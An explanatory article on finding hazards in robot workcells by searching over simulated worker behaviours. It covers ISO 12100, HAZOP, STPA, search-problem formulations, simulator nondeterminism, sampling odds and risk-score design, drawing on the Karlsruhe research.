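# Finding hazards by searching over agent behaviours in simulation

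## How hazards are identified today and what simulation adds

Engineers can test a system's safety by searching for hazards in simulation. They model a robot, vehicle or aircraft system alongside a simulated person or other actor, then use an algorithm to search for actions by the actor that would lead to harm. Tom Huck and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology developed the method for factory floors between 2020 and 2024, as more people began to work next to industrial robots without full fencing between them. They adapted it from adaptive stress testing, which aerospace engineers had used to find failures in aircraft collision avoidance systems.

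In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) tested the method on a robot cell that is fenced on three sides and open at the front. A sensor mat on the floor in front of the opening stops the robot when a worker steps on it. But the mat covers only the front, so a worker can walk around it, stand at the side and reach behind the fence into the cell while the arm is still moving. The mat and the robot both work correctly, but the mat is too narrow to prevent this.

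### Hazard analysis in the design of a machine

The basic standard for machine safety, ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and a hazardous situation as one that exposes a person to a hazard. By this definition, the moving arm is a hazard even behind a perfect fence. From here on, "hazard" has a narrower meaning, which is what Huck's group looks for: a flaw in the design, configuration or programming of a system that lets it reach an unsafe state. This excludes random component failures, such as a mat whose wiring has burnt out, for which engineers have established methods such as fault tree analysis.

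An unsafe state is a single moment in a simulation that violates the written safety specification. For the mat cell, Huck and colleagues counted a state as unsafe if the robot touched the worker while moving fast enough that the collision force could exceed the limit for that part of the body, as given in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. A light touch on the arm does not count. The hazard, by contrast, exists even when nobody is near the cell.

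In ISO 12100, identifying hazards is one step of risk assessment. The designer first defines the limits of the machine: its purpose, the space it needs, who will operate it and how it could foreseeably be misused. Next comes hazard analysis, which the standard calls hazard identification. For each hazard, the designer then estimates the risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and judges whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the designer adds a protective measure, such as a wider mat, and repeats the steps, because the measure may introduce a new hazard. The weakness of this procedure is that a hazard nobody identifies gets no risk estimate and no protective measure.

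All of this happens at design time, often before there is a prototype to take measurements on. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) explains that finding hazards early saves money because less of the design has to change. The European Union's machinery directive also legally requires manufacturers to carry out a risk assessment, and *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024) warns that failing to do so can lead to lawsuits and barriers to selling the machine.

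For finding hazards, the standard mostly recommends intuitive techniques such as brainstorming, and it includes tables of typical hazards that can be used as a checklist. Huck and colleagues interviewed 16 experts from the German automation industry and surveyed another 28 practitioners online. Most of them did their hazard analyses with office software such as spreadsheets. About half had commercial risk assessment programs, but these mainly guide the user through the procedure and produce the documentation, and do not identify hazards. Almost everyone named experience and know-how as the most important factor. Nobody reported using any of the newer methods from the research literature, and a fair share of those who had heard of them thought them unpromising. The sample is too small for general conclusions, though Huck cites other studies that report similar problems.

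The Karlsruhe papers cite some standards in editions that have since changed. They cite the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, but new editions of both parts came out in 2025. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) describes the scope of the new part 2 as robot applications and cells in their intended use and in misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. According to The Robot Report, the new part 1 also contains requirements for collaborative applications that were previously in ISO/TS 15066. ISO 12100 is still in its 2010 edition, which BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2010) lists as current and under review. According to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft of the second edition is dated July 2026 and was open for public comment until 14 September. The draft adds material on cybersecurity and on machines whose behaviour changes through artificial intelligence,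 but it keeps the 2010 definitions of hazard and hazardous situation.

### Guide words and control diagrams

Two methods give a team more structure than a checklist does. One of them, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through a flow diagram of the plant part by part, using a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more" or "other than". Each pairing of a part with a guide word describes a deviation from the plan, and the team asks what would follow from it. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the application guide for the method, also includes guide words for clock time and the order of events. Robots have no pipes or pressures, so researchers have adapted the method as HAZOP-UML, which replaces the flow diagram with software-engineering diagrams of how a person uses the robot.

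For the mat cell, the team would take the step "worker steps on mat" from the diagram and pair it with the guide word "no". This raises the right question, which is how the worker could reach the robot without stepping on the mat, but someone on the team still has to think of the answer.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), introduced by Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a control problem. The analyst draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers, including human operators, with arrows showing the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. Thomas (2020) lists the steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model this control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could occur. A control action can be unsafe in four ways. A controller may fail to give a command when the system needs it, give it when it causes harm, give it too early or too late, or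 stop it too soon or continue it too long.

In the mat cell, the relevant command is "stop", and the first of these cases is the dangerous one, where no stop command is given although a worker is within reach of the robot arm. The analyst then looks for causes, such as a severed cable or a worker standing beside the mat but still within reach. To think of the second cause, the analyst needs to know the width of the mat, the position of the fence and the length of a human arm, none of which is in the control diagram.

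Huck classes both methods as semi-formal because the diagram organises the questions but people still have to find the answers. This also makes the methods hard to automate. They do make a team less likely to forget something. An experienced safety engineer with a floor plan would probably spot the narrow mat anyway, and another standard, ISO 13857, exists to stop people from reaching over or around fences. The case for further tools therefore depends on systems where flaws are harder for a person to see.

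Some such flaws come from interactions between parts. Leveson writes in *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions of components, "none of which may have failed". Thomas (2024) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. In that account, the control system shut off the engines as its specification required, and the craft fell to the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour, even though every component had performed exactly as designed. An engineer checking the parts one at a time would find no fault. STPA was made for this kind of accident, and its diagrams help, but Huck argues from experience in safety engineering that people can only keep track of so many interactions at once.

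Robots add a further difficulty because their safety depends so much on distances and fractions of a second. In another of the Karlsruhe test cells, a light curtain stops the robot when someone walks in, but at one point in its path the arm sticks out too far to slow down in time. Some collaborative robots are allowed to touch people if force and pressure stay under the limit for the body part concerned. An analyst of such a robot has to determine whether a collision is possible, where on the body the robot would hit, and how fast. Diagrams leave these quantities out, and model checking, which automatically goes through the possible states of a formal model, usually has to simplify them heavily.

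Workers also do not always follow the plan. They skip a step, do two steps in the wrong order, walk faster than anyone assumed or take a short cut. Designers cannot dismiss this as the worker's fault. ISO 12100 calls it reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A worker who has dropped a part beside the mat and leans in to pick it up seems to fit that description.

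### Running the cell in simulation

Simulation represents distances and times directly. Many manufacturers already have a three-dimensional model of a planned robot cell, which they use to arrange the layout or shorten the working cycle. The Karlsruhe group proposes using the same model for hazard analysis.

The model has two parts. The system under test is whatever the engineers want to examine, here the robot with its fences, mat and control program. The testing agent is the actor whose behaviour the tester controls, here a simulated worker who can walk, bend and reach. At each small time step, the simulator computes what both do, including where the arm is, whether a foot is on the mat, and how far the robot still travels after the stop signal. A program then checks the state against the safety specification. If the worker has reached an unsafe state, the engineers can replay the run to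 see how it happened.

The tester can treat the system under test as a black box, feeding in a behaviour of the worker and recording what the robot does without using the control program or the equations inside. Huck and colleagues see two advantages. The model can be as detailed as the tester likes, because nobody has to translate it into a simpler formal language first, and the method also works for components that are hard to inspect, such as neural networks or software supplied without its source code. They also note that in their version, an engineer who already suspects the sides of the mat cannot use that suspicion to speed up the search.

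The hazards a simulation reveals depend on what the simulated worker does. The obvious thing to simulate is the nominal behaviour, the one the designers expect when nobody makes a mistake. The worker walks up to the open front, steps on the mat, waits for the robot to stop, takes out the finished part and leaves. In the mat cell, the robot stops as it should. Repeating the run gives the same result, because the simulated cell always responds to the same behaviour in the same way. Changing the worker's speed or moving the path slightly to the left does not help much either, because the worker still crosses the mat and the flaw lies next to it. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) conclude in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* that simulating only the expected behaviour can leave critical hazards undiscovered.

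One could write the deviations by hand, but someone who writes a test in which the worker walks around the mat has already thought of the gap and hardly needs the test to find it. Recordings of real people are another option. Huck describes a tool by Bobka and colleagues that plays recorded human movements back next to a simulated robot. The movements are realistic but fixed, so looking more closely at a dangerous moment means recording somebody again. Simulating everything a worker could do is infeasible, because even a simple cell allows far too many behaviours.

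The remaining option is to let an algorithm choose the behaviours and learn from earlier runs which ones come close to harm. In the mat cell, this guided search found the hazard in nine of ten test runs, while a search that picked the worker's actions at random found it in six. The group had put the flaw into the model on purpose, although the people who designed the test cells did not help develop the method. Huck and colleagues present the technique as an addition to hazard analysis that may catch what the people doing the analysis overlooked. It can show that a system is unsafe by producing an example, but the system may still be unsafe if the search finds nothing.

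Engineers tested other machines this way before anyone tried it on factory robots. Huck and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most simulation-based safety testing until then had concerned autonomous vehicles and aerospace systems. The method is the same for those systems, and only the testing agents differ. For a self-driving car, they may be pedestrians who decide whether to step into the road in front of it.

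## Why finding unsafe states can be stated as a search problem

A search problem consists of a set of candidates and a test for recognising a solution among them. In simulation-based hazard analysis, the candidates are the testing agent's behaviours, and the test is to simulate one and check whether the run enters an unsafe state. Huck defines the problem by five things:

- *M*, the simulation model, which contains both the system under test and the testing agent
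- *s*₀, the initial state from which every run starts
- *S*, the set of all states the model can represent
- *B*, the behaviour space
- *spec*, the safety specification, a function that returns "true" for a safe state and "false" for an unsafe one

Simulating a behaviour *b* produces a sequence of states, one for each time step:

*M*(*s*₀, *b*) = (*s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ)

The unsafe set *U* contains every state for which *spec* returns "false". A solution is a behaviour in *B* whose sequence contains at least one state from *U*.

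The specification has to use quantities that the simulator can supply. For example, to rule out collisions above the force limits, it can require that for every body part, either the distance to the robot is greater than zero or the contact force is within the limit for that part. An engineer can write this rule without knowing any way to break it. The rule defines the unsafe states without listing them, and at the start nobody knows whether the system can reach any of them. For some systems with simple equations, one can calculate all the reachable states and check whether any are unsafe. A detailed three-dimensional simulator only computes one step after another, so Huck samples individual runs instead.

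Huck illustrates the problem with a toy example. A person moves one square at a time on a grid, starting at (0, 0), while a robot works at (0, 3). The only unsafe state is the person standing at (0, 3) while the robot is still working. The robot monitors the squares around it and begins to stop when the person enters one, but stopping takes as long as two of the person's steps. If the person walks straight up to the robot, they spend two steps in the monitored area and the robot stops in time. If they go two squares left, three up and two right, they come in from the side, where the area is only one step deep, and arrive while the robot is still working. A computer could find this flaw by trying all 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences of seven steps. Someone looking at the grid would spot it sooner, as Huck admits, but not in a realistic model where the stopping time depends on the arm's speed and position.

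Huck took the idea of a search problem from Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), whose *Adaptive Stress Testing* looked for near mid-air collisions. Their search controlled disturbances rather than a person's behaviour. Disturbances are anything uncertain in the surroundings, such as the wind or the actions of other vehicles.

### The assumption of a deterministic system

The formulation depends on the assumption that the system under test always reacts in the same way to the same behaviour. Every run also starts from the same state, so the behaviour determines the whole run. For each unsafe state the agent can bring about, at least one behaviour in *B* leads to it. That behaviour is a solution to the search problem, and simulating it once is enough to reveal the unsafe state.

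"Reachable" here means reachable from *s*₀ by a behaviour in *B*. In the test cells of Huck and colleagues, a run consisted of eight actions lasting 0.2 seconds each, and the simulated worker walked at 1.6 metres per second, so the worker could walk about two and a half metres in a run. If a collision is only possible two seconds into the arm's cycle, it is unreachable in these runs, and engineers would have to allow longer runs or start from another state to find it.

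Determinism is a fairly mild assumption for factory robots. The Karlsruhe group leaves out random component faults, so the mat and the robot always work as designed, and an industrial robot mostly repeats a fixed program. Some things still vary, such as the weight of the workpiece, which affects how far the arm travels before it stops. Huck and colleagues suggest assuming the worst case for these. This works for stopping distance because a behaviour that is safe with the longest distance should also be safe with a shorter one, though it causes some false alarms. But some quantities have no single worst value. If the arm sometimes runs half a second late, the delay may protect a worker who arrives early and endanger one who arrives late. Engineers then have to try several delays, which makes the delay another dimension of the search.

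Some controllers can respond differently each time they run the same test, which breaks the assumption that a test always gives the same result. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies systems like this. One is an industrial program that assigns lifts to passengers using a genetic algorithm, which improves solutions through random variation. Another is a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model generates its actions from random noise, so the arm can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

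The simulator can also make repeated runs of the same scene differ. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, repeated scenes with cars and pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine. Positions strayed by up to 59 centimetres from their average, while the group considered one centimetre acceptable. One reason is that game engines run many calculations in parallel, and these can finish in varying order. The deviations stayed within a centimetre only if the computer was at most 75% busy and the run ended at the first collision. A hazard search can easily meet the second condition, since it need not continue after an unsafe state.

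In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin measured how often such deviations change the result of a test. They ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and the number of safety violations differed between runs in 96 of them (43.6%). Collisions with other vehicles were among the violations that varied most. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, the number differed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. In nearly all the CARLA scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three observations. This suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up the scene, so better software might remove much of the problem. These figures do not carry over to CoppeliaSim, the simulator used in Karlsruhe, but they are a good reason to run a few behaviours ten times before trusting any simulator. Repeatable results matter more for a search than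 for a single test, because a search uses earlier results to choose the next behaviour. According to Valle and colleagues, *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) showed that rerunning tests can change both the scores a search algorithm receives and the number of failures it finds.

Randomness is easier to handle if it comes from a random number generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Lee and colleagues let the search choose the seed at every step. Their aircraft software was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, but they could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds from the beginning. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) makes the same point for cars, that each step has only one possible outcome once the search fixes the random elements.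 A solution is then a behaviour together with a seed, which shows that the behaviour can lead to harm, though perhaps not every time.

When the variation comes from the timing of parallel calculations, which seeds do not control, only repeated runs help. If a dangerous behaviour leads to an unsafe state in one run out of ten, a single run will usually miss it, and ten runs have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of revealing it.

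### The size of the space and the odds of a random hit

In the mat cell, the simulated worker has six walking options, including standing still, and six upper-body postures, which makes 36 possible actions at each step. Eight steps give 36⁸ possible sequences, or about 2.8 trillion, and Huck and colleagues gave their search 320 runs. Simulating every sequence at one run per second would take about 89,000 years.

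A second case from Huck and colleagues has fewer actions, but each one is a whole work step. The worker carries parts from a storage station to a robot while a driverless vehicle takes the finished ones away. The worker has four possible actions (walk to the other station, pick up a part, wait, put it down), and a sequence is six actions long, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Three parameters can also vary: the worker's walking speed and the two coordinates of where the part is put down on the table. With five values for each parameter, every sequence has 5³ = 125 variants, which gives 512,000 behaviours in total.

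Simulating all the behaviours would take about six days at one run per second, and less if one first discards impossible sequences, such as those in which the worker puts down a part before picking it up. Huck and colleagues call this infeasible, which may be too strong for this case. The bigger problem is that five values per parameter make a coarse grid. With twenty, there would be almost 33 million behaviours, which would take more than a year to simulate, and a hazard could still lie between two neighbouring values.

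The size of the space does not by itself tell us how hard the search will be, because there may be many solutions. What matters for random sampling is the probability *p* that a randomly chosen behaviour leads to an unsafe state. One run misses with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, all *N* of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

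When *p* is small, it takes about 3/*p* runs to have a 95% chance of a hit.

| Share of unsafe behaviours (*p*) | Chance of a hit in 320 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | about 3 million |

The published results allow an estimate of *p* for the mat cell. Random sampling missed the hazard in four of ten test runs, each with a budget of 320 simulations. Setting (1 − *p*)³²⁰ equal to 0.4 gives a *p* of about 0.3%, or roughly one sequence in 350. With only ten test runs, anything between 0.1% and 0.7% would fit, but even the low end implies billions of unsafe sequences among the 2.8 trillion. Random sampling did as well as it did because the hazard is fairly common, despite the enormous search space. In the cell with the light curtain, random sampling needed only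 28.5 simulations on average.

Guided search becomes necessary when 3/*p* is much larger than the simulation budget. According to Lee and colleagues, this is usual for mature safety-critical systems, whose failures are extremely rare. Suppose a hazard appears only if the worker's first three actions are exactly right. Random runs produce those actions once in 36³ = 46,656 attempts on average, so a 95% chance of finding the hazard takes about 140,000 runs. If a score showed after each action whether it was the right one, a search could use information from runs that end safely to find the actions one at a time, in at most 3 × 36 = 108 attempts. Real scores, such as the distance between worker and robot, are less reliable and can lead a search in the wrong direction.

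### Three different tasks

So far the goal has been to find any unsafe behaviour. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish this from two other tasks. Both of those need a probability *p*(*b*) for each behaviour, meaning how likely it is in real operation. In Huck's notation, the three tasks are:

- Falsification: find any *b* in *B* for which *M*(*s*₀, *b*) enters *U*.
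- Most-likely failure analysis: among all such behaviours, find the one with the highest *p*(*b*).
- Failure probability estimation: calculate *P*(failure), the sum of *p*(*b*) over all such behaviours. For continuous parameters such as speed, the sum becomes an integral.

Suppose there are only two ways to get hurt in the mat cell. A worker leans in beside the mat in one visit out of a thousand, and climbs over the fence in one out of a million. Falsification is complete as soon as the search finds either one. Most-likely failure analysis has to return the leaning. Failure probability estimation should give 0.001001 per visit.

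Lee and colleagues aim for the most likely failure because in many settings the search can almost always find some failure. An oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no driving software could prevent the crash. A search for just any failure might keep returning this one, which says little about the software. Their method assigns a probability to the disturbance *x* at each time step *t*, given the current state, and looks for the sequence that ends in a failure and has the largest product of these probabilities:

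maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … , provided that the last state is a failure

The Karlsruhe group leaves probabilities out, so its method is falsification. Huck argues that a probabilistic model of a worker would need a lot of data and would be valid only for the task in which that data was recorded. This seems right for a new cell where nobody has worked yet. Without probabilities, though, the search can return far-fetched behaviours, and a person has to judge which of them matter. The problem of the swerving car is smaller here because engineers can usually fix a factory cell with a wider mat or a longer fence.

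Of the three tasks, estimating the failure probability takes the most simulation runs. The simplest way is to draw behaviours according to *p*(*b*) and count the share that fail. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate with a standard error of 10% of that value takes about 100 million runs. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing behaviours from another distribution, *q*(*b*), in which failures are more common, and weighting each failure by *p*(*b*)/*q*(*b*). For example, if leaning in beside the mat is a hundred times as common in the simulation as in reality, each failure involving it counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate stays correct on average as long as *q* can produce every possible failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model to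 the results of earlier runs and uses it for all three tasks.

The failure probability is different from the *p* in the table above. The 0.3% for the mat cell is the chance that a worker who picks actions at random, five times a second, ends up in an unsafe state. Real workers do not move like that, so the number measures how hard the hazard is to find, not how often anyone would get hurt.

### Hits and misses

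A safety specification requires that some bad event never happens, so a single run in which it does happen refutes the specification, no matter how the search found that run. The run proves that the model can reach an unsafe state. Whether the real cell can reach one too depends on how accurate the model is.

A search that finds nothing proves much less. Suppose 320 random runs in a cell like the one with the mat all end safely. If 0.9% of the sequences were unsafe, this would still happen about one time in twenty. So at the usual 95% confidence, the result only rules out shares above 0.9%, and more than 25 billion unsafe sequences could remain. This calculation doesn't apply to a guided search, because its runs are not independent samples. Most of them may be variations of one promising but harmless behaviour. *Part-X* describes the lack of any guarantee at the end of the budget as a major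 limitation that keeps falsification out of certification procedures, and proposes an algorithm that bounds the probability that failures remain.

Simulating every behaviour would find all the hazards in the model, but not necessarily all those in the real system. Huck distinguishes between these goals. The first is mainly a matter of computing time, while the second also requires an accurate model. The goals conflict because letting the simulated worker crouch or carry a ladder makes the model more realistic, but each new action multiplies the number of sequences to simulate. Going from 36 actions to 40 raises that number to 6.6 trillion.

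## Choosing the behaviours and the risk score

Before a search can start, engineers have to supply a behaviour space and a way to score each run, as well as the simulation model and the safety specification. The behaviour space determines what the simulated worker can do, and the score lets the algorithm compare runs that all ended safely. A poor choice of either can hide a hazard, because the search cannot find a behaviour that the engineers left out, and a misleading score can use up the search budget on behaviours that never cause harm.

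### Basic movements and work steps

Huck describes a behaviour by a sequence of actions from a fixed list and a set of numbers, the parameters, that determine how the worker performs them:

*b* = ⟨(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ), (*θ*₁, *θ*₂, …, *θ*ₘ)⟩

In the mat cell, the 36 actions are basic movements. In each one, the worker stands still, walks forward, or walks at 45 or 90 degrees to either side, while either staying upright or bending in one of five directions. The actions have no parameters, and Huck and colleagues fixed the walking speed at the value that ISO 13855, the standard for positioning light curtains and similar sensors, assumes for an approaching person. These small movements let the worker take paths that nobody planned, including the one around the mat, but they don't include picking anything up or pressing a button.

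The cell with the driverless vehicle uses whole work steps instead, such as picking up a part. A larger example in Huck's thesis has ten actions, three of which are pressing buttons on a control panel. One button starts the robot, one stops it, and one starts it in an override mode, in which the laser scanner no longer stops the robot when somebody comes close. A worker who presses the override button and then walks up to the robot is in danger. A search over only walking and bending could not find this hazard with any number of runs.

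Work steps have the opposite weakness. The simulated worker walks from one station to the next along a fixed path, and Huck and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out deviations from it. If the mat cell had a work step called "walk to the robot", the worker would cross the mat every time, and the search would miss the gap beside it. Engineers could add points along the path as parameters, but each point adds two more numbers to the search.

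Huck's only general rule for the level of detail is that the parameters should cover whatever is critical for safety. Walking speed is a good parameter to include because it affects whether the robot stops in time. Judging by these examples, basic movements suit a search for hazards caused by the layout of a cell, and work steps suit a search for hazards caused by the order of the work. An engineer who suspects both kinds may need two searches.

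### Checking what the arms can reach

The worker in the mat cell can only get hurt by reaching behind the fence, but the list of movements doesn't include any for the arms. Adding five arm positions would increase the number of actions from 36 to 180 and multiply the number of eight-step sequences by 5⁸, or about 390,000. Huck and colleagues use a reachability check instead.

At each time step, the program first tests whether the robot is close enough for the worker to touch. If it is, the program checks possible shoulder and elbow positions, within the limits of human joints, for collisions with the robot and with obstacles such as the fence. If the arm can touch the robot, the program treats the state as a contact, even though the simulated worker has not reached out. The arm lengths come from ISO 13857, the standard on reaching over and around fences. The model leaves out wrist movement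 and forearm rotation, and instead places a sphere around the wrist that covers every position the hand could take.

The simulated worker always has an arm in the worst possible place. This makes each time step slower to compute but doesn't increase the number of sequences. It also causes some false alarms. The sphere is larger than a hand, and because the program checks each moment separately, the worker can "reach" far to the left and, a fifth of a second later, far to the right. When searching for hazards, false alarms are better than missed hazards because an engineer can replay the run and dismiss them.

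### Ruling out impossible sequences

Unlike most basic movements, work steps depend on each other. If the search tries an impossible sequence, it wastes a run, and Huck warns that this can also leave the simulation stuck in an error state.

Huck and colleagues filter out such sequences with a finite state machine, a small model that lists the situations the worker can be in and the actions possible in each. For the cell with the driverless vehicle, it tracks whether the worker is at the robot or the storage station, and whether the part is at the robot, in storage or in the worker's hands. The worker can always walk or wait, but can pick up the part only when it is at the same station and put it down only when holding it. The worker therefore has two possible actions when the part is at the other station, and three otherwise.

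Every run starts with the worker at the robot and the next part in storage, so the first action can only be walking or waiting. Continuing from there, there are 5 possible sequences of two actions, 13 of three, 35 of four, 96 of five and 266 of six, and the six-action total is down from 4,096. With the variants in speed and placement, 33,250 of the 512,000 behaviours remain, and simulating them all would take about nine hours instead of six days. The number of sequences still grows by a factor of about 2.8 with each further action, and a workflow of twelve actions would have about 127,000.

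A script can apply these rules before the first simulation, without any information about the robot or its safety measures. But someone has to write the rules, and it is easy to exclude too much. In Huck's control panel example, the worker can press a button only when not carrying a part. A real worker could hold a small part in one hand and press the override button with the other, and the search would miss any hazard that depended on this. The safest rules exclude only what is physically impossible, because a rule against everything awkward or forbidden would also remove the mistakes that the search is supposed to try.

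### Distance from the expected sequence

When a longer workflow has more possible sequences than the budget allows, Huck and colleagues first simulate the ones closest to the nominal behaviour. They measure closeness by error distance, the smallest number of basic errors that turns the nominal sequence into the other one. The basic errors, taken from Hollnagel's work on human error, are inserting an action, omitting one, substituting one for another, and swapping two neighbouring actions.

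In the cell with the driverless vehicle, the nominal sequence is:

walk, pick up, wait, walk, put down, wait

The first wait gives the vehicle time to clear the area. Swapping it with the walk that follows gives "walk, pick up, walk, wait, put down, wait", which has an error distance of 1. The worker now waits only after crossing the vehicle's path. Of the five possible swaps of neighbouring actions, the state machine rejects only the one in which the worker picks up the part before walking to it. The sequence "walk, wait, wait, pick up, wait, wait" differs from the nominal sequence in the second, fourth and fifth actions, so it requires three substitutions and has a distance of 3.

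All sequences have the same length, so if the worker forgets the first wait and only five actions remain, the group adds an arbitrary one at the end. They define this as a single error. However, they calculate distance with the Damerau-Levenshtein algorithm, an existing method for comparing words, which in its usual form would count both the missing wait and the added action as edits. A search that simulates close sequences first would then reach forgotten steps later than it should.

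The error distance assumes that people mostly follow the plan and make occasional mistakes. If a worker made each kind of mistake one time in a hundred, independently of the others, a particular combination of three would occur about once in a million cycles. The Karlsruhe group does not have the actual probabilities, so it uses the distance instead. This is a crude substitute because it gives every error the same weight, and forgetting to wait is probably much more common than putting a part down at the wrong station. The distance is also suitable only for deciding which sequences to test first. The hazardous sequences the group later found in this cell were on average about three errors from the plan, so a search limited to single mistakes would have missed many of them.

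### How realistic the worker needs to be

Giving the simulated worker too few actions makes the search miss hazards, while giving it too many produces hazards that could never happen. Huck and colleagues worry more about the missed hazards. An engineer can dismiss an unrealistic hazard after watching the replay, but nobody will investigate one that the search never found. This argues for a generous list of actions, at least until unrealistic behaviours take up most of the simulation budget.

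The Karlsruhe worker is a simple figure named Bill that comes with the simulator. Robotics researchers have since built much more lifelike simulated people, mainly to test robots that learn their movements from data. In *HARP-Bench*, Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026) put animated people next to a robot arm in 37 table-top tasks. The people hold out objects, put some of them away, or get in the robot's way. Their movements come from recordings of actors and other people, and some of their actions start when the robot's gripper reaches a certain place. But the researchers wrote the events and their timing in advance. They state that the benchmark does not capture the full variability of human behaviour and that "simulated safety is not evidence of safe deployment."

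In *HRIBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated the movements with an AI model that turns written descriptions into human motion. Many of the results were unusable, with bodies passing through objects or hands missing their targets. After automatic checks and manual inspection, 786 of 2,000 sequences remained. This filter does a similar job to the state machine, but it has to simulate each sequence before rejecting it, which the state machine does not. It also catches physical faults that a list of work steps cannot show.

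Neither benchmark searches for hazards. In some HRIBench tasks a person deliberately disrupts the robot's work, and Liu and colleagues fixed these disruptions in advance so that every robot would face the same ones. That makes the comparison fair, but it also means the person never exploits a particular robot's weaknesses. A hazard search could perhaps use such recorded or generated movements as its actions and choose their order and timing. The worker would then move more naturally, but still only in ways that someone had recorded or described, so those would have to include leaning in beside a mat.

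### Why a yes-or-no result is not enough

A search that uses only the safety specification can do no better than random sampling until it happens to hit an unsafe state. If the first 100 runs all end safely, the specification gives them all the same result, even though the worker may have stood in a corner in one run and passed a hand five centimetres from a fast-moving arm in another. The search then has no information to guide it towards more behaviours like the second.

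Ideally, the score would be the distance from each state to the nearest unsafe one, but Huck points out that nobody can calculate this without knowing the unsafe states in advance. The group can't use ISO 12100's notion of risk either, because it has no probabilities for a worker's behaviour. Estimating the expected severity of a situation would also take many extra simulations, and the score is meant to reduce that number. Huck therefore computes the score from quantities that the simulator supplies at every step. The score is a rough guide for the search, and people make the final judgement about the risk.

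### The three-case risk metric

For the cell with the driverless vehicle, Huck and colleagues use a risk metric that distinguishes three situations. In the formulas, *d* is the distance in metres between the robot and the nearest part of the body, *F* is the estimated contact force, and *F*ₘₐₓ is the force limit for that part of the body.

| Situation | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is slow | 0 | Stopped robot, 0.1 m away: 0 |
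| The robot is fast, without contact | e^(−*d*) | 0.5 m away: 0.61 |
| The robot is fast, with contact | *F*/*F*ₘₐₓ + 1 | Contact at 80% of the limit: 1.8 |

The user sets the speed threshold for a fast-moving arm, typically 0.25 metres per second at the arm's fastest joint. The program computes the score at every time step and uses the highest value as the run's score. Suppose the worker starts two metres from a fast-moving arm, which scores 0.14, and comes within half a metre, which scores 0.61. If the robot then stops, the run scores 0.61. If it keeps moving and hits the worker at 80% of the force limit, the run scores 1.8.

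The engineers turn the score into a safety specification by choosing a threshold. A threshold of 1 makes every contact with a fast robot unsafe, while a threshold of 2 makes only contacts above the force limit unsafe. The group used 1.7, which corresponds to 70% of the force limit. Huck explains that they chose this stricter value to find a wider range of unsafe states.

Huck chose the exponential function because it never exceeds 1, which keeps the score of every near miss below that of every contact. The alternative, 1/*d*, grows without bound as the worker gets closer. At 40 centimetres it would already score 2.5, more than a collision at the force limit. The exponential score depends on the unit of distance. With distances in millimetres, half a metre would score e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is practically zero, and the score could not guide the search until the worker was almost touching the robot.

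The force estimate follows a model in ISO/TS 15066 that accounts for the robot's speed and the part of the body it hits. The same bump therefore scores higher on the face than on the hand. The specification also limits pressure, but the score leaves it out because it is very hard to estimate. A thin edge could therefore exceed the pressure limit while the score still looks acceptable.

The score can also lead a search towards harmless collisions. On one side of the mat cell, the worker can reach the fast outer part of the arm. On the other side, the worker can reach only the slow part near the base, where a collision stays below the force limit. If such a harmless collision reaches 30% of the limit, it scores 1.3, while a run on the dangerous side that ends five centimetres short of a serious collision scores only 0.95. A search that follows the score would keep trying variations of the harmless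 collision. Huck and colleagues traced the one test run in which their guided search missed this hazard to a problem of this kind.

They were using an earlier version of the score at the time. For near misses, it multiplied e^(−*d*) by the ratio of the force a collision would cause to the permitted limit, and capped the result at 1. At half a metre, an arm that could hit with 150% of the permitted force scored 0.91, and one that could hit with 50% scored 0.30. Both score 0.61 in the three-case metric. The earlier version also gave a near-zero score when a barrier completely separated the worker from the robot. The three-case metric has no such exception, so a worker 30 centimetres from a fast robot but behind a solid fence scores 0.74. The three-case metric is simpler, but the earlier version may be better for a cell with many fences.

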